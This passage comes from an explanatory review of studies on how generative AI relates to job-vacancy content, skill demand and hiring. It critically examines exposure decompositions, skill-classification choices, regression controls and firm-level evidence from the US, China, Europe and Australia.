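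More than a third of the fall from the peak came by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, and nearly half came in the third quarter of 2023 alone. Wang, Wei and Wang note that the 2023 drop coincides with the release of AI products for companies, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, though they don't claim that these caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise at the end of August, two months into that quarter, so it can hardly explain a fall in the quarter's average. Such an abrupt drop looks more like a shift in hiring or a change in the data than like thousands of employers gradually rewriting jobs.

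Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reports a similar decline. Tasks that AI could plausibly do fell from 29% of the activities listed in vacancies in early 2022 to 25.5% in early 2025. Revelio attributes the decline to companies building AI into their operations. But its comparison also starts around the peak, so it probably includes a fall that began before ChatGPT.

### Different jobs or different content?

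Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because the exposed jobs change. Wang, Wei and Wang separate the two with a Kitagawa decomposition, a method from demography. Suppose there are only two types of job, with these made-up figures:

| Job type | Exposure before | Exposure after | Share of vacancies before | Share of vacancies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
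| Office jobs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Shop jobs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 60% |
| **Average exposure** | **0.40** | **0.32** | | |

The average falls by 0.08. If *w* is a job type's share of vacancies and *E* its exposure, with 0 for before and 1 for after, the change is

Σ (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × *E*₀ + Σ *w*₀ × (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + Σ (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × (*E*₁ − *E*₀)

where Σ means adding up over the job types.

The first sum is the effect of advertising different jobs. It changes the shares and keeps exposure at its old level, which gives −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04. The middle sum is the effect of changed content. It changes exposure and keeps the old shares, which gives 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05. This slightly overstates the effect, because office jobs have fallen from half of all vacancies to 40%. The last sum corrects for that by adding −0.1 × −0.1 = 0.01. The total is −0.08.

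Fixed scores would have captured only the −0.04, half of the true change. These figures are shares, so the number of office vacancies could have held steady while their share fell.

Wang, Wei and Wang did this calculation by comparing each quarter with 2021, using their cells as the job types. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, they attribute 52% of the decline in exposure to changes in which jobs were advertised, 39.5% to changed content within similar jobs and 8.5% to both together.

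The researchers calculated these percentages by adding up the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs, so they are not strictly shares of the decline. In the example above, the sizes add up to 0.10, so this method would give 40%, 50% and 10%. As shares of the actual fall of 0.08, the figures are 50%, 62.5% and −12.5%. The published percentages show which kind of change was larger, but multiplying them by the total fall does not give the amount of exposure each kind removed.

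As a second check, the team used regressions to compare vacancies from before and after ChatGPT's release. Average exposure fell from 0.404 to 0.389. Changes in the observable characteristics of vacancies, such as occupation, industry and location, explained about two-thirds of that fall. Occupation alone accounted for about 90% of the explained part.

### Senior and junior vacancies

The same calculation by seniority gives the following results.

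| Vacancies | Share of sample | Average exposure | Different jobs | Changed content | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 7% | 0.43 | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 87% | 0.38 | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 6% | 0.58 | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Senior jobs are the most exposed, which an occupation score can't show because it gives a senior and a junior accountant the same number. Wang, Wei and Wang conclude that senior vacancies adjusted earlier and mainly through a change in which jobs employers advertised, while junior vacancies adjusted in more varied ways. But advertising different jobs was the largest part of the adjustment in all three groups, and changed content mattered less for junior vacancies than for senior ones, so the difference is smaller than their conclusion suggests. Junior vacancies stand out mostly in the last column, because employers advertised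 more junior posts in cells where exposure was falling and fewer in cells where it was rising.

The shift away from exposed senior jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have started it. These shares also don't show whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring, because they describe the make-up of junior vacancies, not their number.

### Why else exposed tasks might disappear from vacancies

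If the phone company stops asking agents to write up calls because software now does it, AI has substituted for that part of their work. The 39.5% is the most direct evidence of such substitution from text scores so far, but other changes would produce the same figure.

A cell's average exposure can change because hiring shifts between employers. Suppose one phone company's agents mostly answer emails (exposure 0.7) and another's mostly handle disputes (0.3). If the first company stops hiring, the average for agents in that industry falls, and the decomposition counts this as a change in job content even though neither company rewrote its advertisements. The Civil Service results suggest this could matter, since most of the variation between roles was among roles with the same profession and grade. To rule it out, a researcher would have to follow the same employer's advertisements for the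 same job over time.

Employers may also describe the same work differently. GPT-5-nano was instructed to treat tasks that need substantial in-person contact as unexposed. If a company calls staff back to the office and changes "advise customers" to "advise customers face to face", the task's classification may change from exposed to unexposed. Remote vacancies fell from 6.1% to 5.1% of the sample after ChatGPT's release. Employers who draft advertisements with generative AI may also change the wording without changing the job. Ledingham and colleagues found little sign of this in the Civil Service, where the average number of tasks per vacancy rose only from 9.7 in 2019 to 10.2 in 2026. However, the Civil Service is a single employer with a common format.

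The rise in average exposure before ChatGPT is the hardest part to attribute to AI. Wang, Wei and Wang show that it came almost entirely from changes in the mix of jobs, because content within cells hardly moved until late 2023. If ordinary changes in hiring raised average exposure by 0.017 in about a year, they could also have lowered it by as much afterwards. The 52% they attribute to the mix of jobs is therefore weak evidence of an effect of AI.

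The researchers checked for this because exposed work is concentrated in sectors such as finance and information, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates. They repeated the decomposition within each sector, holding the sectors' sizes fixed. The mix effect shrank modestly but still turned negative in the third quarter of 2023, and the content effect barely changed. This rules out shifts between sectors as the explanation, but not a slump that hit programmers harder than receptionists in the same sector.

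### In China, the content moved the other way

Chen and colleagues scored 752.6 million vacancies posted on five Chinese job sites between January 2022 and June 2026. A model extracted short phrases from a sample of 2.3 million job descriptions, and the team merged phrases that meant the same thing into a catalogue of 44,479 tasks and 20,721 requirements. One entry, "maintain client relationships", covers 797 phrasings. A model scored each entry once for how much of the work AI could speed up or take over. Pattern-matching software, rather than a model, then found the entries in every vacancy. A rephrased task therefore usually keeps its score.

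Between the last quarter of 2023 and April 2026, average exposure fell by 0.012. Chen's team calculated that it would have risen by 0.012 if each occupation's weight had stayed at its starting level. The shift towards less exposed occupations therefore lowered the average by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that. The team got nearly the same result when they also held constant the mix of industries within each occupation.

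The American study found that content within similar jobs became less exposed. The Chinese study found that it became slightly more exposed, as one might expect if AI lets employers give one person more writing and analysis to do. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Chinese comparison starts after the sharp fall in exposure in the American data, doesn't separate junior from senior jobs, and includes candidate requirements as well as tasks. Still, the Chinese result is evidence against treating the removal of exposed tasks from jobs as a general effect of generative AI.

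Chen's team also tracked broad groups of tasks, such as analysis in accounting. An occupation that was 0.1 more exposed lost about 12% of its share of vacancies relative to others, while a similar difference in exposure cost a group of tasks about 8% of its share of mentions. The tasks declined more slowly because they also appear in occupations that aren't shrinking. The team says a business cycle could explain these patterns as well as AI could.

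### How often would a person agree?

Wang, Wei and Wang do not report comparing their scores with human coders' scores. They averaged their scores by occupation and found a high correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, which use nearly the same rule. The correlation supports their ranking of occupations, but their main findings are about changes over time.

An error that grows over time could produce those findings, though a constant error wouldn't affect them much. Suppose true exposure is 0.40 throughout. If the models miss 10% of exposed work in 2021 and 15% in 2025, perhaps because advertisements have become longer or vaguer, measured exposure falls from 0.36 to 0.34, a fall as large as the one the researchers found. Testing for this would require human labels for a sample of vacancies from each year.

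Ledingham and colleagues compared their scores with people's, though not year by year. They averaged the ratings of eight language models and asked 15 specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service to rate the same 71 tasks. The models' average had a correlation of 0.89 with the specialists' average, while single models ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. The specialists agreed much less with each other, scoring 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging removes much of this noise, but a study that uses one model for each step doesn't get that benefit. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) also used a panel of models from different companies and generations.

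Scores also depend on the choice of model. When Ledingham and colleagues rescored 10,000 vacancies with older versions of two of their models, the scores were about 0.1 lower, five times the fall in the American study. The ranking of roles also changed, with correlations of only 0.54 and 0.36 between the old and new versions. Results from teams that used different models are therefore hard to compare, even if each team used its own model consistently.

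The model can also make errors when it lists the tasks. In 200 Civil Service job descriptions, it found an average of 12 tasks per description, while a human reviewer found 8. If the model splits writing reports into three tasks but counts calming angry callers as one, writing gets more weight in the score than the employer intended.

People agree more when the question is more concrete. For *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people labelled collaboration and communication skills in vacancies for software and machine-learning engineers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.97, while the kappa between a language model and each person was 0.70 to 0.72. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, two coders judged whether sentences described a skill when two automatic methods disagreed. The coders agreed in 75% of these hard cases, a kappa of 0.49.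 Whether AI could halve the time a task takes is harder to judge than either of these, so human labels would be an imperfect standard too.

### When AI changes the score itself

Scoring each vacancy from its own text creates a problem for predicting hiring. If employers who adopt AI remove exposed tasks from their advertisements, those that use AI most will have the lowest exposure scores.

Ledingham and colleagues avoided this by fixing each group's exposure at its average over the three years before ChatGPT's release. Each group is a combination of department, profession and grade. In the first year after the release, more exposed groups did not advertise significantly fewer posts. In the second year, a group one standard deviation more exposed advertised about 10% fewer posts than its earlier level would predict, relative to other groups. The researchers didn't observe which departments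 used AI, and the gap between more and less exposed groups had already begun to shift in the months before the release. The estimate barely changed when they used only those months as the baseline.

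## What did studies of 2018 to 2023 vacancies find about the skills employers want?

An exposure score describes the work in a vacancy. Other researchers count the skills employers request in each advertisement and check which ones become more common where AI spreads.

The best-known study of this kind, by Mäkelä and colleagues, exists in two versions with different data, methods and results. Elina Mäkelä and Fabian Stephany wrote the February 2025 version, which uses 11.7 million US vacancies from 2018 to 2023. Only 47,871 of them, or 0.4%, were AI vacancies. The current version, last revised in June 2026, has five authors and adds the UK, Australia and New Zealand, bringing the total to nearly 30 million vacancies. Its US sample is smaller, at 10 million, and some of its analysis extends into 2024.

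### Labelling skills in advance

The labels "complementary" and "substitutable" are forecasts. For the 2026 version, the team searched earlier research for skills that AI was expected to make more valuable or to replace. They chose seven complementary groups: analytical thinking, digital literacy, resilience, technical proficiency, ethics, working with others and self-efficiency. They also chose four substitutable groups: summary and reporting, language and text review, customer service, and office and financial administration.

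The same research also lists basic data skills, information management and forecasting as replaceable. The team left these out because they expected employers to ask for them alongside AI skills. That expectation is reasonable, but it meant the test excluded the skills most likely to contradict the prediction.

To choose the skills in each group, the team used software that measures how close two phrases are in meaning. They compared the group's name with every skill on Lightcast's list that appeared in more than 1,000 vacancies, then picked by hand from the ten closest matches. A vacancy that lists at least one skill from a group counts as asking for the whole group.

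Some skills are classified oddly. "Tactfulness" is in the resilience group and appears in 128,776 vacancies, twice as many as "Resilience". Bookkeeping counts as substitutable, but accounting, which is over six times as common, is in neither set. The language and text review group includes "English Language", so a vacancy for warehouse packers who speak English is counted as requiring a substitutable skill. "Customer Service" appears in 2.6 million vacancies, more than a quarter of the US sample. Many of these must be for waiters, shop assistants and receptionists, who serve customers in person.

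These oddities matter because "Customer Service" alone accounts for 62% of all mentions of substitutable skills, and "English Language" for another 15%. A fall in demand for substitutable skills therefore mostly means that employers are writing "customer service" less often. If the phone company keeps its agents only to calm angry callers, because the chatbot does everything else, its advertisements will still ask for customer service, and the study will count this as demand for a skill AI can replace.

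### Inside AI vacancies

In the 2025 version, AI vacancies had 22% higher odds than other vacancies of asking for a complementary skill, and 35% lower odds of asking for a substitutable one. The odds are the chance that a vacancy asks for the skill divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 40% of other vacancies asked for a complementary skill and 40% for a substitutable one, the figures for AI vacancies would be about 45% and 30%.

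Mäkelä and colleagues write in their abstract that AI vacancies are "nearly twice as likely" to require skills such as resilience, agility or analytical thinking. The regression found a much smaller gap than that phrase suggests, although the gap for a single skill can be larger than the gap for a whole group of skills.

For the 2026 version the team ran a separate regression for each skill group:

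log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (AI vacancy) + controls

*p* is the chance that a vacancy asks for a skill group, and *e*^*β*₁ is the odds of this in AI vacancies divided by the odds in other vacancies. The controls are experience, education, year, region, industry and occupation. These regressions use only 4.5 million of the 10 million US vacancies, probably because the rest did not state the experience required. The table gives the results as percentages, with "none" where the team could not distinguish the difference from zero. The last column compares AI vacancies that ask for a skill group with AI vacancies that don't.

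| Skill group | Label | Odds in AI vacancies, compared with others | Pay in AI vacancies that ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical proficiency | Complementary | +27% | None |
| Self-efficiency | Complementary | +25% | −6% |
| Analytical thinking | Complementary | +19% | −4% |
| Resilience | Complementary | +12% | +5% |
| Working with others | Complementary | +12% | None |
| Digital literacy | Complementary | None | −10% |
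| Ethics | Complementary | None | None |
| **Any complementary skill** | | **+20%** | **−4%** |
| Language and text review | Substitutable | +12% | −7% |
| Summary and reporting | Substitutable | None | None |
| Customer service | Substitutable | −14% | −10% |
| Office and financial administration | Substitutable | −24% | −9% |
| **Any substitutable skill** | | **−15%** | **−9%** |

The figure for complementary skills is close to the earlier one, but the gap in substitutable skills has shrunk from 35% to 15%. The team changed both the skill lists and the sample, so it isn't clear which change narrowed the gap. Only two of the four substitutable groups are rarer in AI vacancies, and one is more common. The abstract of the 2026 version lists digital literacy among the skills that are more common in AI vacancies, although its coefficient is zero.

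The differences are largest among people who use AI. In sales, the odds that an employer asks for a complementary skill are 2.1 times as high for AI vacancies as for other vacancies. The ratio is 2.4 in office and administrative support and 1.3 in management. The gap narrows sharply as the required experience rises, perhaps because employers want judgement and teamwork from senior staff whether or not the job involves AI.

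All these results depend on how the study treats the length of an advertisement. When the team also controlled for the number of skills in each vacancy, the coefficient on complementary skills turned negative. They report this in the appendix but argue against the control, because they found that it always lowers the link between any two groups of skills. In a list of fixed length, each skill leaves less room for the others.

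They are right, but leaving out the control causes the opposite problem. Suppose employers care equally about complementary skills in AI vacancies and all others, so each non-AI skill listed has a 5% chance of being complementary in both kinds of vacancy. An ordinary vacancy with 13 skills, Lightcast's average, then has a 49% chance of including at least one complementary skill. An AI vacancy with 26 non-AI skills has a 74% chance because its list is longer. If the AI vacancy instead lists 13 skills in total, four of them AI skills, the chance is 37% because only nine others are left.

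A fairer comparison would exclude AI skills and measure what share of the remaining skills is complementary. The team plotted the skills in AI vacancies and found that complementary skills appeared alongside AI skills more often than substitutable skills did. That supports the contrast between the two groups, but it doesn't establish that AI vacancies list more complementary skills than other vacancies of the same length.

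### Pay

The 2025 abstract reports a significant wage premium for complementary skills, giving the example that data scientists are offered 5% to 10% more if they also have resilience or ethics skills. That premium applies to one occupation and two kinds of skill. Across all AI vacancies, the same version found that those asking for complementary skills offered 4.1% less than those that didn't.

The 2026 version's overall estimate is still −4%, from 9,990 AI vacancies that stated pay, and three of the seven complementary groups have a significant wage penalty, although its abstract also reports "meaningful wage premiums", particularly in management, sales and finance jobs that involve AI. The evidence for management and for business and finance is a comparison of salary distributions, which doesn't hold experience or industry constant.

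A pay penalty doesn't show that AI makes these skills less valuable. An advertisement for a highly paid research engineer may list only programming tools, while one for a junior analyst also lists self-motivation and computer literacy. The regression controls for stated experience and education, but not for every difference between the two jobs.

Even a solid premium would not establish complementarity, because the regression covers only AI vacancies. If employers pay 5% more for resilience in AI jobs and 5% more for it in all other jobs, AI has added nothing to its value. Complementarity would imply a larger premium in AI vacancies than in comparable vacancies without AI, and neither version reports that difference.

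### Outside AI vacancies, in the 2025 version

To look for spillovers from AI hiring to other jobs, Mäkelä and Stephany measured how demand for complementary and substitutable skills varies with demand for AI skills across industries, occupations and regions. They report in the abstract that a doubling of AI demand across industries is associated with a 5% rise in demand for complementary skills, even outside AI vacancies. They call the overall effect "clearly net positive", because the complementary effects are up to 1.7 times larger than the substitution effects.

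The 5% comes from an elasticity of 0.054, meaning that 1% more AI demand goes with 0.054% more demand for complementary skills. Multiplying this elasticity by 100 overstates the increase when AI demand doubles, which is 2^0.054 − 1, or 3.8%.

The 1.7 comes from computing occupations, which are the jobs closest to AI development and are overrepresented in Lightcast's data. When vacancies were grouped by region, the substitution estimate was larger than the complementarity estimate, so the sign of the net effect depends on how vacancies are grouped.

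The spillover equation, as written in the paper, has no fixed effects. Banks have always asked for more analytical thinking than building firms, and they also hire more AI specialists, so the estimated spillover from AI includes that lasting difference.

The equation for complementary skills also controls for demand for substitutable skills, and vice versa, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Suppose AI leads employers in some industries to replace "customer service" with "problem solving" in one advertisement out of twenty. The share of advertisements asking for complementary skills rises by 5 percentage points, and the share asking for substitutable skills falls by 5. A regression that compares only industries with the same change in substitutable skills can't detect this effect, because no industry had one change without the other. But the control helps if advertisements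 are getting longer, because both kinds of skill then become more common, and controlling for one removes some of that growth from the other.

The estimates are also only correlations, since companies that already value problem solving may be the ones that take an interest in AI.

### Four countries in the 2026 version

The later version drops the claims about doubling and the factor of 1.7. It no longer uses the opposite skill group as a control, and it adds year fixed effects and looks at individual companies. It calculates the share of AI vacancies among all vacancies for each company, industry or region in each year. It then relates that share to the share of other vacancies that asked for each kind of skill.

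The table shows how many percentage points the second share changes when the first rises by one point. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Country and unit | Complementary skills | Substitutable skills |
|---|---|---|
| US, companies | +0.57 | −0.81 |
| US, industries | +10.77 | −3.74 |
| US, regions | +4.46 | −1.51 |
| UK, companies | +0.75 | −0.17* |
| UK, industries | +6.08 | +1.38* |
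| UK, regions | +1.25* | +1.24* |
| Australia and New Zealand, companies | +1.66 | −0.31* |
| Australia and New Zealand, industries | +7.94 | +0.74* |
| Australia and New Zealand, regions | +18.23 | +3.96 |

Mäkelä and colleagues found that, in eight of nine comparisons, complementary skills are more common where AI vacancies are more common. Substitutable skills are significantly less common only in the US. The researchers found no reliable link in the UK, and in the regions of Australia and New Zealand, substitutable skills are more common where AI vacancies are more common. They nonetheless write in the abstract that the trends, including the fall in substitutable skills, hold across all these countries.

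The American result comes mainly from one skill group, customer service. When the team removed it, only a very small negative relationship remained. The company-level regressions include fixed effects for industries but not for companies, so they compare different companies in the same industry. For example, if an online retailer hires machine-learning engineers and a chain of shops hires shop assistants, the regression links AI with less demand for customer service even if neither company has changed what it wants.

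The complementary result is stronger because it also appears when the team groups vacancies by industry. Those regressions seem to include industry fixed effects, which would compare each industry with its own past, although the team lists fixed effects only for companies among its controls.

The size of the estimates is a reason for caution, however. When the AI share of a US industry's vacancies is one percentage point higher, the share of its other vacancies that ask for a complementary skill is about 11 points higher. For companies, the figure is about half a point. If AI changes what employers want from the rest of their staff, the effect should be clearest in the companies that use AI. The company figure may be too low, since a single firm's share of AI vacancies is a noisy measure of how much AI it uses. The industry figure may be too high, because AI vacancies grew fastest in industries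 that were changing in other ways, such as moving their services online. The regional estimate of 18 points for Australia and New Zealand is based on only 62 observations and does not include region fixed effects.

The team also compared companies that had at least one AI vacancy with companies that had none. In the US, the share of non-AI vacancies asking for complementary skills was 5.9 percentage points higher at companies with AI vacancies, and the share asking for substitutable skills was 2.6 points lower. In Australia and New Zealand, the differences were +6.0 points for complementary skills and −0.8 for substitutable skills. The UK figures are almost certainly a copying error, because they match those of the previous regression to the last digit even though the sample is five times as large.

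### Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg

Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, also used Lightcast data, but they measured AI by how exposed each occupation was to it instead of by AI vacancies. They studied 75 million vacancies from September 2018 to December 2023. To allow for turnover, they weighted the vacancies to match the jobs people started, according to the European Union's labour force survey.

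A language model extracted the skills from each advertisement and translated them into English, which produced four million distinct skills. People agreed with the extraction in about 85% of cases. The researchers labelled 526 of the skills by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest into eight groups: AI, data, prediction, judgement, decision-making, leadership, social skills and everything else. The groups don't assume which skills AI will replace, so the data can contradict any forecast.

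The classifier may overcount AI, data and prediction skills. In 2023, it identified at least one of these skills in 49% of vacancies in Luxembourg's agriculture. Either the sector advertises mainly office jobs online, or the classifier counts ordinary record-keeping as a data skill.

Between 2018 and 2023, employers asked for social skills in 87% of vacancies, data skills in 28%, prediction in 4% and AI in 2%. Demand for AI skills grew by 29% over the period, and demand for the other named groups grew too, by between 8% (social skills) and 21% (prediction). The average number of skill groups per vacancy rose by 7.3%. This general growth in requirements may have little to do with AI, since employers also ask for more when they have plenty of applicants.

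To isolate the effect of AI, Feimi and colleagues used an exposure index that changes every year. Engberg and colleagues built the index by tracking progress in nine areas of AI and linking it to the abilities each occupation needs. Feimi and colleagues then kept only the part of each occupation's exposure that they could predict from earlier computer science research, using a database of 10 million publications. This deals with reverse causality, because hiring in 2022 can't have influenced papers written years before.

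Within detailed occupations, the average yearly rise in exposure had these effects on demand for each skill, as a percentage of its average level:

| Skill group | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| AI | +13.2% |
| Prediction | +8.6% |
| Data | +2.5% |
| Judgement, decision-making, leadership | No clear change |
| Social skills | −2.5% |

Over five years, the first effect would raise average demand for AI skills by about 66%, more than twice the actual growth. Other factors may have held back AI hiring, or the estimate may be too large.

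The fall in social skills appears to contradict Mäkelä and colleagues, who found teamwork and collaboration more common in AI vacancies. The difference is probably due in part to how each team grouped skills. LISER's social group covers everything that involves dealing with people, so it would include both teamwork, which Mäkelä and colleagues call complementary, and customer service, which they call substitutable. If customer service fell by enough, the whole group would fall even if teamwork rose. The teams also studied different jobs, since an AI vacancy is often for a specialist who builds AI systems, while an exposed occupation may include many clerks with no experience of them.

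LISER's evidence for complementarity is that employers increasingly ask for AI, data or prediction skills together with judgement, decision-making or leadership. Rising exposure makes this combination 3.6% more common each year. But the combination would also become more common if only demand for the technical skills grew. Based on the averages in LISER's brief, the share of vacancies asking for at least one AI, data or prediction skill would grow by roughly 2.5% to 4% a year. If judgement were no more closely tied to technical skills than before, the combination would grow at about the same rate, so the 3.6% is what one would expect without any new complementarity.

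Vacancies in exposed occupations rose by 9% a year relative to less exposed ones, which compounds to 54% over five years. Feimi and colleagues conclude that AI is boosting the occupations it affects most. They argue that the productivity effect outweighs the loss of social skills within each job. If vacancies rise by 9% and the share that list social skills falls by 2.5%, the number that list them still rises by about 6%.

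An effect of 54% is hard to credit to the AI of 2018 to 2023, when few employers were using it heavily. Hiring in 2022 can't have influenced earlier research papers, but those papers predict high exposure for the same kinds of occupation throughout, mainly office and professional work. If employers wanted more office workers after the pandemic for other reasons, the method would count that growth as an effect of AI. LISER's web summary of the brief, which has the same title, contradicts the finding: "AI changes the skill mix of vacancies, not their number".

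The sample has also grown. LuxProvide, which runs Luxembourg's supercomputer, described an earlier run of the study in *How AI Is Redefining Competencies in Europe’s Labour Market* (2025), with 33 million vacancies from 2018 to 2022. The later run has 42 million more. One additional year can't account for that increase, so the team must have widened its data as well.

### Following the same employers

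The OECD's working paper *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (2024) found different trends depending on the comparison it used. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the share of vacancies asking for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points. Demand in these occupations also rose for finance, administration and clerical skills, some of which Mäkelä and colleagues count as substitutable. But when the paper followed the same workplaces over time and compared more exposed workplaces with less exposed ones, it found that demand for these skills was beginning to fall.

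The two OECD results are compatible, because employers in general may have been asking for more skills while exposed workplaces raised their requirements less than others or started to lower them. But the second result casts doubt on the spillovers that Mäkelä and colleagues report. It covers much the same skills and compares the same workplaces over time, which Mäkelä and colleagues' company regressions do not do.

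*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) covers 14 million vacancies posted by listed Chinese firms from 2018 to 2022, and uses a trained classifier to match their requirements to ESCO, the European Union's catalogue of skills. Firms that adopted AI asked for a wider range of skills. They also asked more often for skills that the 2022 update added to an occupation's 2018 standards.

One explanation the paper offers is that AI lets firms describe their current requirements more precisely. If so, some of the additional skills were always part of the job, and advertisements now list them. This would help explain why studies that count a vacancy as complementary if it mentions even one complementary skill find so much complementarity. Better wording is less likely to explain the new skills, but firms that adopt AI early may also make other changes early, and those changes could be the cause.

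Most of these vacancies predate the wide use of generative AI at work, and French data from after that point look very different from LISER's, which end in December 2023. Maurin (2026), in *Generative AI and the Changing Demand for Skills*, used government records of vacancies, applications and hires to compare occupations that required IT skills before ChatGPT's release with occupations that required none. Vacancies and hires fell for IT specialists and for office jobs where IT skills were common, mainly after AI tools for professionals spread in late 2023.

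Fewer of the French vacancies required IT skills, and posted pay did not rise. Each vacancy attracted more applicants, and they were younger and less educated than before. Maurin concludes that generative AI lowered the level of IT skill these jobs need, and that because pay was too rigid to fall, more people applied for each job instead. Something similar happened to inventory clerks when computers took over the expert part of their work, except that the number of inventory clerks grew.

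## Do employers exposed to AI, or using it, advertise fewer jobs?

Maurin's French figures compare occupations, so they can't show whether the employers that adopted AI were the ones that advertised fewer jobs. Economists who track individual employers have reached opposite answers, depending on whether they compared employers by their exposure to AI or by their adoption of it.

### Exposed workplaces advertised less

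Acemoglu and colleagues scored about a million American workplaces for exposure to AI, based on the jobs each advertised in 2010–12, then measured how their vacancies had changed by 2016–18. They counted a firm's vacancies in one local labour market as one workplace, and left out the information sector and professional and business services, the main suppliers of AI. Because the score comes from the earlier job mix, a firm's later decision to buy AI can't have affected it.

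More exposed workplaces later advertised more AI jobs, about 16% more per standard deviation on Felten's score, and fewer other jobs. The table gives the approximate percentage change in non-AI vacancies per standard deviation of exposure. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Felten's score | Webb's score | Suitability for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
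| All workplaces | −13.8 | −17.2 | +7.0 |
| Similar firm size, same local labour market and industry | −11.9 | −6.7 | +2.1* |
| The same, but only workplaces still advertising at the end | −8.4 | −4.7* | 0.0* |
| Workplaces of the same firm | −4.8 | −2.2 | +1.0* |
| Same firm, with equal shares of sales and office vacancies | −4.0 | +1.5* | −3.0 |

Felten's score gives a fall in job advertisements in every row of the table, and Webb's does in most rows. Suitability for machine learning gives no consistent result, which the team expected because that score is also a poor predictor of which workplaces hire AI specialists. The finding therefore depends on which score is used.

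The estimate shrinks by more than half when the team compares workplaces within the same firm. If a bank buys one AI system for all its offices, their hiring may change together, and this comparison will miss part of the effect. The larger estimates can overstate the effect, because they include any other reason why firms with many office workers advertised less than their rivals.

Part of the fall also comes from workplaces whose vacancies disappeared. Only about a third of the workplaces were still advertising at the end of the period. Some of the others must have closed, but the web crawlers may have stopped picking up adverts from some. These drops to zero have a large effect on the measured fall because the team replaced the logarithm, which is undefined at zero, with a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine. On that scale, a drop from ten vacancies to five counts as 0.69 and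 a drop from ten to none counts as 3.0.

A 14% fall in vacancies can correspond to a smaller fall in employment. The researchers calculated each workplace's employment from its yearly vacancies, assuming that 40% of workers leave each year, and estimated that non-AI employment fell by 7.2% per standard deviation of AI exposure. The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so the estimate is also consistent with no fall in employment.

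The timing is the best evidence that the fall is related to AI. AI vacancies began to grow quickly around 2015. Exposure on Felten's score was associated with almost no change in non-AI vacancies between 2010–12 and 2013–15, but with a 12% fall between 2013–15 and 2016–18. The pattern is less clear on Webb's score, because exposed workplaces were already advertising 7.5% less by 2013–15. Burning Glass's count also diverged from the official one in the later years, which would affect the estimate if the company lost more office vacancies than others. Older software is unlikely to explain the fall, because the estimate hardly changes when the team controls for Webb's score for ordinary software.

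The content of the advertisements changed too. For each workplace, the team separately totalled the falls and the rises in how often its non-AI vacancies mentioned each skill. At the average workplace, the falls came to 4.7 mentions per vacancy between 2010 and 2018 and the rises to 6.3. At workplaces one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the falls were larger by 0.83 and the rises by 0.95. Most of the change was in a few families of skills, including engineering, analysis, marketing, finance and information technology. This fits the idea that AI removes some tasks and creates others, but advertisements for office work probably list more skills to begin with, which gives employers more to drop and add for any reason. When workplaces are compared only within the same firm, the more exposed ones still have larger falls but no longer have larger rises. The team suggests that new skills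 may appear throughout a firm or at its headquarters, rather than only where the exposed work was.

### Too small to see in whole industries

The team found no matching fall in employment across industries or occupations. Between 2010 and 2016, employment grew 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, with a standard error of 0.08. The industry data end before most of the surge in AI hiring. The occupational data run to 2018 and show no clear effect on employment with any of the three exposure scores.

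The team also reports no effect on occupational wages, although one of its estimates differs from zero. On Felten's score, pay in occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2018 (standard error 0.06). The other two scores give no similar result, and the table has 27 estimates, so this one could be due to chance.

One reason for the lack of wider effects is that the fall per standard deviation of exposure differs from the fall that AI caused. Exposure explains only about 1.6% of the variation in AI vacancy growth between workplaces. Allowing for this, the team calculates that AI adoption driven by an employer's mix of tasks lowered non-AI hiring by about 1% in finance and 0.9% in manufacturing between 2010 and 2018. The calculation ignores knock-on effects between firms, and the team advises caution with it. A 1% fall spread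 over eight years would be very hard to find in industry statistics.

### Firms that invested in AI grew

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured how much AI work firms did rather than how much their jobs allowed. They used 535 million career profiles to count the AI workers at US listed companies. To identify these workers, they first scored each skill in Burning Glass vacancies by the share of vacancies listing it that also ask for AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a programming library, scores 0.9 and Microsoft Office 0.003. They then looked for the highest-scoring skills in the profiles.

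Firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment. The employment figure counts staff rather than vacancies, but growth of that size would normally require more job advertising.

The team found no sign that the investing firms were growing faster before they invested, as they might have been if success had let them afford AI. The additional growth appeared two to three years after the investment. The team also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's growth only by changing whether it takes up AI. Some firms had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research, so they could hire specialists more easily when demand for AI took off, and they grew faster as a result. The method fails if these recruiting links helped firms grow in some other way.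 The team checked two possibilities, the universities' strength in computer science generally and their overall ranking, and neither accounted for the result.

The growth came with more trademarks and more patents for new products. Sales per worker and patents for better production methods did not change. Under the task model, sales per worker should have risen if AI had mostly replaced people, because the same sales would need fewer workers. These firms seem to have grown by selling new products, which takes more staff. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on existing tasks may miss this use of AI.

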